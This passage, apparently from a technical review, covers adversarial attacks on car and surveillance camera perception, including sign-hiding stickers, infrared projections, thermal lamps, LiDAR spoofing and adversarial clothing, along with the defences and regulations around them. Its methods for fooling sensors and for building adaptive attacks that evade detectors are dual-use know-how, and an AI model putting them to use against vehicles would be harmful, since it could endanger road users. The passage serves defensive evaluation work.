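The test measured only what the cars displayed. A driver who notices the stop sign will stop whether or not the symbol appears, so a hidden sign matters more in a car that brakes for signs by itself.

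RAND similarly concludes that, in military use, attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues think that a major reason for the failures may be a feature they call spatial memorization. A car with this feature stores a sign's type and position as soon as it recognises the sign, and deletes them only after passing that position. In the hidden-sign experiment described earlier, C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, even when it had been in view for only one second. Tracking software typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds.

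Sign memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a sign appears in 30 frames, and the frames are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames has to work in all 30, because a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. The chance of this is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

A fake sign has to fool the car only once. If it works in 10 per cent of frames, the chance of at least one false reading is

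1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

Real frames are not independent. If the 30 frames formed three independent blocks of ten, with the same result throughout each block, the hiding attack would succeed in 73 per cent of approaches (0.9³) and the fake sign in 27 per cent. Sign memory would still hinder the hiding attack and help the fake sign, but far less.

The team's new metrics replace single frames with the time a car needs to store a sign. Let d be the distance from which the system normally detects the sign, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to store the sign. The car then has d / (v t) chances to store it during the approach. The testers divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames, f, in which the attack works in each one. The success rate for hiding a sign, which the team calls SysHA, is

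SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d / (n v t)).

For faking a sign, it is

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ))^(d / (n v t)).

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other. Its average success rate is 50 per cent, whether it hides a sign or fakes one. If the system keeps detected signs in memory, however, hiding the sign never succeeds and faking it always does.

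The team then recalculated the success of the three published attacks on stop signs against the detectors they originally targeted, in each of six 5-metre stretches.

| Attack | Average share of frames | Weakest stretch | Success rate with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, which did little good because the detector usually found it at close range.

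These percentages depend heavily on t, which the team did not measure precisely. The team knew only that one second was enough, so it averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15 per cent if t is one second, but only 2 per cent if t is half a second. The metric is therefore better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would work on a particular car.

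On six detectors that the attacks' designers had not used, the attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1 per cent of frames. Accounting for sign memory reduced the calculated success rate to 12.6 per cent, which Wang and colleagues consider similar to the low rate on the real cars. The calculation did not cover speed limits, so the closest comparison is with the stop-sign tests alone, of which two of 12 succeeded (17 per cent). The two figures are compatible, but 12 tests on two cars are too few to confirm the formula.

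The results for individual cars also suggest that sign memory is only part of the explanation. C1 resisted all six patterns, although it no longer stored the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested. C2 stored signs for at least a minute but was the only car that the attacks fooled. C1 may have stored signs for less than 20 seconds, which the test could not detect. The team's rule for stop signs also favored C1, because an attack counted as failed if the car displayed the symbol even briefly.

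The two successful patterns must have hidden the sign from C2 almost continuously. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. If the car can store a sign within one second, and a pattern has an independent 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, the pattern would succeed in 25 per cent of approaches. It would succeed in all three of three approaches less than 2 per cent of the time. At normal speed, a pattern would have to hide the sign for only a few seconds, so these two might well work on a road too, if they also work in different light and from different viewing angles.

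The new metrics can reverse the ranking of attacks. SIB's designers had proposed one pattern to hide a stop sign and another to fake one. On the detector the patterns were designed for, the hiding pattern worked in about three times as many frames as the faking pattern. When sign memory is taken into account, however, the hiding pattern's calculated success rate is 45 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the faking pattern. On other detectors, the rates are 12 and 64 per cent. Wang's team tried only hiding attacks on its four cars, so the prediction that fake signs would fool them more easily is untested.

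Sign memory can also remove almost all the benefit of a technical improvement. One published refinement nests a small pattern inside a larger one so that a fake sign works both near and far. It raised the average share of frames in which the sign worked from below 70 per cent to above 80 per cent. With sign memory, it raised the calculated success rate only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

An attack that makes one speed limit look like another is harder to assess, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cars keep their first reading of a sign or replace it with later ones. If a car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. Otherwise, the car displays the limit it reads in the last few metres.

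### A commercial device on a test bench

On the roof, testing one car with the full set of signs took more than two hours. A hardware-in-the-loop test is much faster because the device stays on a bench and nobody has to drive. Jendrny tested a commercial traffic sign recognition device this way for a bachelor's thesis at FernUniversität in Hagen, *Einsatz von Hardware-in-the-loop Systemen*. The Federal Office for Information Security took part in the work.

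The device faced a screen that showed photographs of roads with speed-limit signs. A signal generator simulated the car's speed, so the device behaved as if it were moving, and a computer read its output from the data bus. An ordinary webcam beside the device captured the same scenes for five neural networks, which Jendrny used to compute attacks and to compare with the device.

The signs came from 72 photographs taken on German roads. Some signs were dirty, bent or partly hidden by branches. Without an attack, the device recognised 70 of the 72. This check was important because the device was designed for real roads and might not have worked properly in front of a screen.

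Jendrny then used saliency maps to find the pixels that mattered most to the five networks and changed between 1 and 5 per cent of the image. Ten ways of choosing the pixels and five amounts of change produced 50 altered signs from each photograph, or 3,600 in all. Showing them to all six systems made 21,600 trials.

The commercial device gave a wrong answer, or none within two seconds, in 2,068 of its 3,600 trials (57 per cent). Jendrny counted both as errors, so this figure includes signs that the device did not find as well as signs that it misread. The five networks had error rates of 26 to 56 per cent, but their task was easier because they received only the part of the picture that contained the sign, while the device had to find the sign first.

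Patterns from one of the two networks that Jendrny's project had trained from scratch defeated the device in 83 per cent of trials, compared with 34 per cent for patterns from Inception-v3, an image-recognition network adapted to traffic signs. The more effective patterns changed fewer but larger areas of the sign, which may be why they worked better.

Strangely, the patterns behind the 83 per cent figure fooled the network they came from in only 53 per cent of trials. Perhaps the device was sensitive to conspicuous patches in any position, not just the computed ones. Patches of the same size in random places would have tested this, but the thesis reports no such control. The 3,600 trials are also far from independent, because they used only 72 photographs, 40 of which showed a 70 km/h sign.

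In the last step, Jendrny replaced the screen with real signs. Twelve of the altered images had fooled all six systems with only 1 per cent of the pixels changed. Seven of these came from signs that at least one system had misread without an attack, and two of the other five were identical. That left four patterns, all for 30 km/h signs, which Jendrny imitated with small black and white stickers.

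The device did not report any of the four altered signs, although it recognised the unaltered control sign each time. Three of the five networks read all four as 80 km/h. A fourth misread three of them, and the fifth read all four correctly, although it had misread the same patterns on the screen. The attacks on the commercial device therefore also worked on real signs, at least for these four similar patterns. Jendrny had chosen them because they had worked on every system, so the result does not show how often an average pattern would work.

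The device's failure rate on the bench was more than eight times the attacks' success rate on the cars in Wang's study. The products, attacks and signs all differed. The bench test also left out most of the approach, because the device received each sign at one fixed distance. It therefore measured f in Wang's formula for a single stretch. A car with sign memory would have had further chances to recognise the sign as it came closer.

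Even so, the bench helps a team decide what to test on a track. With 3,600 trials, the team can discard most patterns and spend its few hours with a real car on the most promising ones. Jendrny suggests replacing the still photographs with videos of cars driving past signs, which would also let a laboratory test sign memory on the bench.

### Project noRecognition

Some people want to fool commercial surveillance cameras to protect their privacy. Bill Swearingen, an American security professional, started Project noRecognition to find patterns for clothes and cars that stop AI software from recognising the wearer or the vehicle. According to Fast Company Middle East, he ran 31.7 million digital tests, using 11 AI models in all, to find patterns that confuse several models at once. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, reports 31 million patterns rather than tests. If each pattern were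 tested on several models, there would be fewer different patterns than tests.

A search on this scale will find some patterns that score well by chance. Suppose 31 million useless patterns each get 20 trials, and the detector misses a person 10 per cent of the time whatever they wear. It would miss the wearer in eight or more trials for about 13,000 of the patterns. The best-scoring patterns therefore need a new test on pictures not used in the search.

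hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post that summarises the project's research under its other name, reports a test on people whose pictures were not used in the search for the pattern. The detector, which came from the software of a commercial surveillance camera, missed the person in 148 of 240 digital trials (62 per cent) when the pattern covered the whole garment. The project also tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate, because any large garment hides part of the body. The post does not give the black garment's rate for these 240 trials, so it is unclear how much of the 62 per cent was due to the pattern.

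Fabric also folds and stretches as people walk, and fine details disappear when the wearer is far from the camera. The digital rate therefore gives little indication of how well a printed shirt would work in a street. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported that much of the work was still being done in simulation and that Swearingen hoped to test the patterns in front of real cameras soon. In August, Paganini called the results promising but described "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

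The first public test took place that month at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, Swearingen and the media company Donut Media drove the patterned Toyota Yaris past a camera made by Flock, an American company whose cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. Swearingen said afterwards that they had proved the pattern worked.

A single demonstration is weak evidence, particularly with a camera that often fails anyway. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the town of Roseville in California reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. Recognising a vehicle is a different task from reading its plate, and other towns may have better results. But a camera that failed on 71 per cent of ordinary cars would have an 18 per cent chance of failing five times in a row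 without any attack.

A better test would be to drive the same car past the camera with the pattern and with a plain wrap, in random order. Suppose the camera missed the car in six of ten passes with the pattern and in one of ten with the plain wrap. If the pattern had no effect, the chance that at least six of the seven misses would occur with the pattern would be only about 3 per cent.

Independent tests are even more important because the project is raising money by selling clothes. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that most such clothing is "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. Without serious testing, he sees no reason to trust it. People who rely on a shirt that does not work may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and they get no feedback on whether a camera has recognised them.

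TechSpot points out that the pattern does not stop the camera from recording. Even if the software misses the car, a person who watches the recording later will still see the Yaris and its unusual paint job.

### The law, software updates and manufacturers' answers

Testers can usually show a printed sign to their own car on private land without breaking the law. Altering a real traffic sign is an offence in most countries, and a test on a public road could endanger people who have not agreed to take part. Wang and colleagues made sure that nobody else was on the roof and that the patterns were not visible from any public road.

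The law is less clear when testers go beyond watching the product's normal outputs. For example, reading the data bus may breach a rental contract. Copying an AI model out of a camera's software can raise copyright and trade secret questions, and the rules for security research differ between countries. Testers avoid most of these problems if they only watch the dashboard display, but they learn much less.

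A software update may have changed which patterns work, including those that fooled C2. Wang and colleagues give the cars' model years but not their software versions. The cars are also anonymous, so another team cannot repeat the test on the same model, and owners cannot find out whether they drive a C2. If somebody tried the patterns on all five named models today and none worked, the cause could be an update or slight differences in lighting or printing.

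A device on a bench is easier to keep unchanged than a car that receives its updates over the air. The laboratory can leave the old software on one unit, install the update on another and show both the same images. If only the updated unit recognises the altered signs, the update is the likely cause.

Updates are a particular problem for people who wear a pattern, because a printed shirt can't be altered when a company changes its detector overnight. The designer Adam Harvey made an earlier kind of camouflage, CV Dazzle, which used make-up and hair to disguise the light and dark areas of a face. The first designs targeted the Viola-Jones algorithm, then a popular face detector. Harvey describes CV Dazzle as a strategy that has to evolve with the technology, and stresses that each design is specific to an algorithm and a wearer.

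Little is known about how manufacturers respond to such tests. Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results before publication. The only response they report is the agreement to keep the cars anonymous. They do not mention whether C2's manufacturer reproduced the fault, found its cause or repaired it. The Hagen thesis does not name the maker of the device it tested and reports no reply from the company.

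## Turning observed reactions into protection

A manufacturer has to find the cause of a weakness before repairing it, because a remedy for one cause often does nothing about another. For example, training a car's AI model on more pictures would not correct the camera's view if a film had shifted it by 20 degrees.

| Cause of the wrong reaction | Remedy | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor records something it should not | Change the sensor | A filter blocks infrared patterns that people can't see | The camera performs worse in the dark |
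| The image processing relies on an assumption that an attacker can break | Check the signal | The software ignores a heat lamp when it sets the contrast | The check may also alter harmless scenes |
| The AI model relies on features that are easy to disturb | Retrain the model | Developers add scratched images to the training data | New patterns may still work |
| One sensor is wrong and another is right | Compare sensors | The LiDAR contradicts the camera | The software has to know which one to trust |
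| The car cannot correct the fault while driving | Stop safely | The car pulls over | False alarms stop cars that have no fault |

Changing the sensor is the most thorough remedy because the false signal never reaches the software, but it usually makes the sensor perform worse in normal use. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues explain in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that many carmakers leave out infrared filters because these weaken a camera in poor light and make lane markings harder to detect. A hood around a thermal camera's lens reduces ghost images but narrows the view. Bhupathiraju and colleagues consider the narrower view acceptable for some surveillance cameras but not for vehicles. Most of the teams have therefore tried to solve the problem in software.

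### Repairing the thermal image

The thermal-camera team developed a separate remedy for each of the three weaknesses it had found.

The first concerns contrast. A heat lamp produces a sharp spike in the count of pixels at very high temperatures. The new software finds such spikes and excludes them when it sets the brightness scale. In the earlier example, a lamp at 200 °C reduced the difference between a pedestrian and the road from 119 brightness levels to 19, and excluding the lamp would restore all 119. The team tested this outdoors with a pedestrian next to a heat source, taking 100 images at each of four distances. One detector, Faster R-CNN, found the pedestrian 96.3 per cent of the time at 20 metres, 98.1 per cent at 15 metres and every time at 10 and 5 metres.

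To check for side effects, the team applied the remedy to 565 recorded images that contained only harmless heat, such as sunlight. The results had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to normally processed images, where 1 means identical. This is encouraging, but the score covers the whole image, and a distant pedestrian occupies so few pixels that the average would barely change if the remedy erased them. Counting the pedestrians detected before and after would have been more useful.

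The second remedy stops hot objects from corrupting the camera's calibration. The software counts the consecutive images in which each pixel's correction has risen. If the count passes a limit, the software stops updating that pixel until the correction starts to fall. This suppressed the false patch that a lamp had left after 30 seconds in front of the Boson camera. The software could also treat a person standing still as a fault. However, when a pedestrian stood 5 metres from the camera for five minutes, the updates paused for only 3.6 seconds in total, because small body movements kept resetting the count. The detector still recognised the pedestrian with 92 per cent confidence.

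A ghost always appears across the image centre from its source, so the third remedy uses software to find objects hotter than about 80 °C and darken the point opposite each one. This removed every ghost in the team's tests. People are too cool to trigger the darkening, but if the software darkened a spot too much, an attacker could hide a real pedestrian there by placing something hot on the opposite side of the image. Bhupathiraju and colleagues do not report testing this case.

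These remedies change processing inside the camera, so only its manufacturer can easily install them. According to heise online's *Study* (2026), the team alerted some manufacturers but does not expect to learn whether they acted, because such companies rarely disclose their algorithms.

### Similarity scores for stereo cameras

Stereo software gives every possible match between its two images a similarity score and normally uses only the best match. The other scores can show when the resulting distance is unreliable. On the back of an ordinary car, the best match might score 0.95 and the next 0.60, but on a striped panel, three matches might score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. With scores that close, the distance is little better than a guess.

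Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence for stereo cameras that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false distances. They also found existing defences ineffective against their striped patterns. Their summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the new defence.

Ordinary fences would presumably set off such a check too, and the alarm could be justified, because the camera's estimate of the distance to a fence may really be unreliable. The software still has to decide how to treat the missing distance. If it assumes empty space, the car may hit the fence, but if it assumes an obstacle, an attacker can stop the car with a striped poster. It could instead estimate the distance from the object's edges, where the pattern ends and the match is clearer.

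Retraining has had limited success with stereo cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes models trained on images containing attack patterns, but the protection carried over poorly to patterns with a different layout. Even a model trained on every layout in the study might fail against an attacker who added new shapes.

### The noise fingerprint of a camera

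Marco Calipari, who led the Munich film experiments, and four co-authors have also developed PRISM-D, a program that looks for tampering in a car's camera images while the car is in use. TUM lists the PRISM-D paper as the winner of a best paper award at a 2026 conference on vehicle security but gives no results.

PRISM-D relies on a method from photo forensics. No two pixels on an image sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. If L is the light that reaches a pixel, the pixel records approximately

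I = L (1 + K) + noise,

where K is a small deviation that stays the same from picture to picture. The pattern of all these deviations is called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), and it serves as the camera's fingerprint. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) explains how investigators use it. They remove the visible content from many pictures and average what is left, which gives an estimate of the fingerprint. They then do the same with a single new picture and compare the remainder with the fingerprint. If part of the picture does not match, somebody may have replaced it.

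In principle, PRISM-D should expose an attacker who feeds false images into the car's software or pastes an object into real ones. It should not expose an attacker who tampers with the lens, as with the Munich film. The film changes the light L, but the light still falls on the same pixels, so the fingerprint K remains intact. PRISM-D should miss stickers, stripes and lamps for the same reason.

The fingerprint is a weak signal, and remnants of the picture's content easily mask it. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for a single photograph may be far too high for video. Suppose a program checks one area in each of 20 images per second. If 0.5 per cent of the checks wrongly raised an alarm, it would produce 360 false alarms an hour. If the program waited for three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, it would produce about one false alarm every 110 hours. But successive images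 look much alike, so the errors would tend to cluster and the real rate would be higher.

The usual thresholds also make the false-alarm rate hard to predict. Gardella, Musé and colleagues (2023) point out in *PRNU-Based Source Camera Statistical Certification* that investigators set these thresholds by testing on a collection of pictures, which does not give an accurate rate for a particular detection.

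A software update that changes how a camera processes images could make its fingerprint harder to detect. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) examines cases where the fingerprint and the new picture have gone through different processing. For small areas of the picture, and with a threshold that allowed 0.5 per cent false alarms, the detection rate fell by an average of 17 per cent. A carmaker that changed its image processing might therefore have to measure each camera's fingerprint again.

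### Infrared patterns and the F1 score

Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns, invisible to people, onto traffic signs. When a camera filmed the signs from a car driving at up to 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of frames, depending on the attacker's goal and the car's speed.

Several existing defences are poorly suited to this attack. One covers part of the picture at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes, but covering a digit on a speed limit sign changes the answer even without an attack. Another looks for labels that change from frame to frame, but in one of the team's videos, the model gave the same wrong answer in all but one of 163 frames.

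A traffic sign contains only a few shapes, and the projected pattern adds many more. The team's own detector therefore uses a general-purpose AI model to divide the picture into separate shapes and raises an alarm if their number exceeds a threshold.

The team reports the result as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds. With TP for attacks found, FP for false alarms and FN for missed attacks, they are

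precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN),

and the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN).

The score is 100 per cent only if the detector finds every attack and never raises a false alarm.

| | Stationary camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked pictures | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold | 22 shapes | 9 shapes |
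| Clean pictures rejected | 0% | 3.4% |
| Attacks missed | 2% | 25.3% |
| F1 score | 99% | 85% |

The 99 per cent comes from the stationary camera. From the moving car, the detector found about 865 attacks, missed 293 and raised 16 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 1,730 / 2,039, or 85 per cent. Zimmer and colleagues think the result was worse because some signs were up to 30 metres away and therefore small in the picture.

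Even 85 per cent is probably optimistic, because the team seems to have chosen each threshold on the same pictures it used to measure the result. The two thresholds also differ so much that a car would have to adjust its threshold to the size of the sign. Seeing no false alarms in 54 clean pictures is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent.

The F1 score also depends on how common attacks are. In the moving test, 71 per cent of the pictures showed an attacked sign. If the share on real roads were one in 10,000, a million pictures would include 100 attacks. The same detector would find 75 of them and raise about 34,000 false alarms. Its F1 score would drop to 0.4 per cent, although it worked as well as before. The number of false alarms per hour of driving would be more useful to a carmaker than the F1 score.

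Accuracy, the share of all pictures that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser attacks on cameras that was more than 90 per cent accurate on a small computer. If only one picture in 10,000 showed an attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

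Zimmer and colleagues compare their detector, the shape counter, with two older defences, smoothing the image and adversarial training. At least 62 per cent of attacks succeeded against each of the older defences, compared with 25.3 per cent against the shape counter. However, they tested the older defences on digitally altered images and the shape counter on pictures from the car, so the comparison does not show how much better the shape counter is.

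### What comparing sensors can stop

Combining data from several sensors can protect a car when an attacker fools only one of them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that simple false laser points, placed without regard to the camera, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some algorithms that combine camera and lidar data.

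This protection failed against points placed in line with a real object, an attack the researchers tested in more than 75 million scenarios. The attacker needed to know only roughly where the object was, and randomly scattered points worked about as well as points arranged in the shape of a car.

Specialised defences failed too. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, and ShadowCatcher checks whether an object casts a believable shadow, an area behind it that the laser can't reach. These checks work well against an isolated false object but are less useful against false points in line with a real object, probably because the real object also blocks the laser and casts a shadow. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that the attack got past a third defence, SVF, and would probably get past a fourth.

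The attack works because a single camera can't measure distance well, so a sensor that measures it better would help. Power Systems Design (2022) lists two remedies that the research suggests: cameras with three-dimensional vision and data from nearby cars. Suppose the real object is 20 metres away and the false points are at 10 metres. With the stereo camera from the earlier example, an object at 20 metres would shift by 6 pixels between the two images and one at 10 metres would shift by 12, so the software could easily tell them apart.

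Both remedies have weaknesses, since stripes can mislead a stereo camera and another car can send false positions. But the attacker would now have to carry out two attacks at once and make them agree, which is considerably harder. Khan and Hasan added phantom objects to both camera and LiDAR recordings, however, and their results suggest that software would often accept such matching false data.

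The rule for combining the sensors also determines how many of them an attacker has to fool. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the LiDAR reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a pedestrian. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide the pedestrian. With a third sensor and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool two sensors either to stop the car or to hide a pedestrian.

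### Adaptive attacks

Most of these defences came from teams that had just invented an attack and wanted to stop it. A successful test against that attack shows that the defence works as intended, but is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the defence and changes tactics. Such an attacker will use whichever attack the defence handles worst. If a detector catches 99 per cent of the original patterns and 40 per cent of a variant that works just as well, its detection rate against an informed attacker is 40 per cent.

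To carry out an adaptive attack, a laboratory first assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. It then identifies what the defence measures. For the infrared detector, this is the number of shapes N. Next, it adds that measurement to the attacker's calculation. The attacker no longer just looks for the pattern δ with the greatest effect A on the AI model, but solves

maximise A(δ), subject to N(x + δ) ≤ 9,

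where x is the picture of the sign and 9 is the threshold. This might lead to a pattern with fewer and larger blocks. The laboratory then projects the new pattern onto a real sign and counts a success only if the model misreads the sign and the detector stays silent. If the attack fails, the laboratory tries other approaches before it concludes that the defence works. If the attack succeeds, the developers improve the defence and the process starts again.

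Restricting the pattern may also weaken it. A defence that forces attackers to use less effective patterns is still useful, and the adaptive test measures how much it helps.

| Defence | Attack designed to get around it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depth model retrained on scratched images | Yes | Distance errors almost as large as before |
| Camera-LiDAR fusion and checks on laser data | Yes | All eight algorithms still vulnerable |
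| Stereo models retrained on attack patterns | Partly, with unfamiliar layouts | Limited protection |
| Three remedies for thermal cameras | No | – |
| Shape counter for infrared patterns | No | – |

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* shows why such a test matters. New scratches designed for the paper's retrained depth model shifted its night-time estimates about as much as the earlier scratches had shifted the original model's.

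An adaptive attack could target fairly obvious weak points in the thermal remedies. The contrast remedy depends on detecting a sharp spike, which heat spread over a range of temperatures might not produce. The calibration remedy resets its count whenever the correction falls, so a varying heat source might keep the count from ever reaching the limit. Either attack might be too weak to matter, but nobody can know without testing it.

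For PRISM-D, the natural choice is the copy attack described in *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020). The attacker estimates a camera's fingerprint from its pictures and adds it to a picture from another device. Investigators can detect the forgery if they have the pictures the attacker used, because the forged fingerprint matches those pictures more closely than it should. However, a car is unlikely to have stored them.

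Laboratories should also test a defence against attackers with the opposite goal. For example, the sign memory in some commercial cars makes signs harder to hide but easier to fake, so a team that tested only hiding attacks would have missed the greater vulnerability to fake signs.

### Stopping safely

According to Netzwoche, the Munich researchers want cars to respond to detected tampering by either warning of a faulty sensor before departure or stopping safely at the roadside.

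The warning before departure is the easier of the two. A false alarm delays departure by only a few minutes, so the manufacturer can make the check very sensitive. In a depot, a robotaxi's camera could view a board in a known position, and a film that shifted the board by 20 degrees in the image would be obvious. A scratch would show up only if somebody also shone a bright light at the camera. No check in the depot can protect against stripes or lamps along the route.

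Stopping at the roadside is harder because the car needs its sensors to do it. Through the film, the edge of the road 20 metres ahead would appear almost 7 metres from its true position. A car that relied on that camera to pull over could end up in a ditch or in oncoming traffic. It therefore needs at least one other reliable sensor and a way to identify it. If it has none, slowing down in its lane with the hazard lights on may be the least dangerous choice, except on a motorway.

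False alarms are also much more serious on the road. In a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would make ten cars a day stop for no reason, some of them in tunnels or on busy junctions.

An attacker can cause such alarms deliberately, and more easily if the detector is more sensitive. Bhupathiraju and colleagues include emergency braking and freezing among the goals of an attack on thermal cameras. A lamp that sets off the tampering alarm would be enough to stop a car, and using one would probably take less skill than hiding a pedestrian from the camera.

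Manufacturers can limit the harm with a graded response. A car could first slow down, leave more space and rely on its other sensors, and pull over only if the alarm continued. A fleet operator could also compare reports. If many cars raise the alarm at the same junction and recover afterwards, the cause is probably beside the road, whereas a single car that raises it everywhere probably has a damaged sensor. A laboratory should also test the response by measuring how little effort it takes to make the car stop.

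### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, applies to cars and entered into force in January 2021. The European Union has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which the regulation was adopted.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test before approval that the protection works. The approval authority checks this with its own sample tests. The manufacturer must also keep watching for attacks once the cars are on the road, and the cars must provide data that investigators can use to analyse attempted attacks. Such data could help identify attacks that use stickers or films, which might otherwise look like ordinary accidents.

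An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers have to consider. One entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A film on a camera seems to fit this description. But the regulation does not specify which attacks on cameras or LiDAR to test, and it sets no maximum success rate for them. A manufacturer that rates the risk as low may therefore do little testing against such attacks.

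Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or civil drones, which the Act leaves to the rules for their own sectors. The Act requires the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Until it does, Regulation 155 remains the main source of a carmaker's duty to test against attacks.

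Article 15 is more directly relevant to cameras that identify people by their faces at a distance, which the Act classes as high-risk where it permits them. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set starting dates of August 2026 for such systems and August 2027 for AI safety components in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Makers of face-identification cameras would already have to comply under the original timetable, but would have another year under the latest dates in the proposal.
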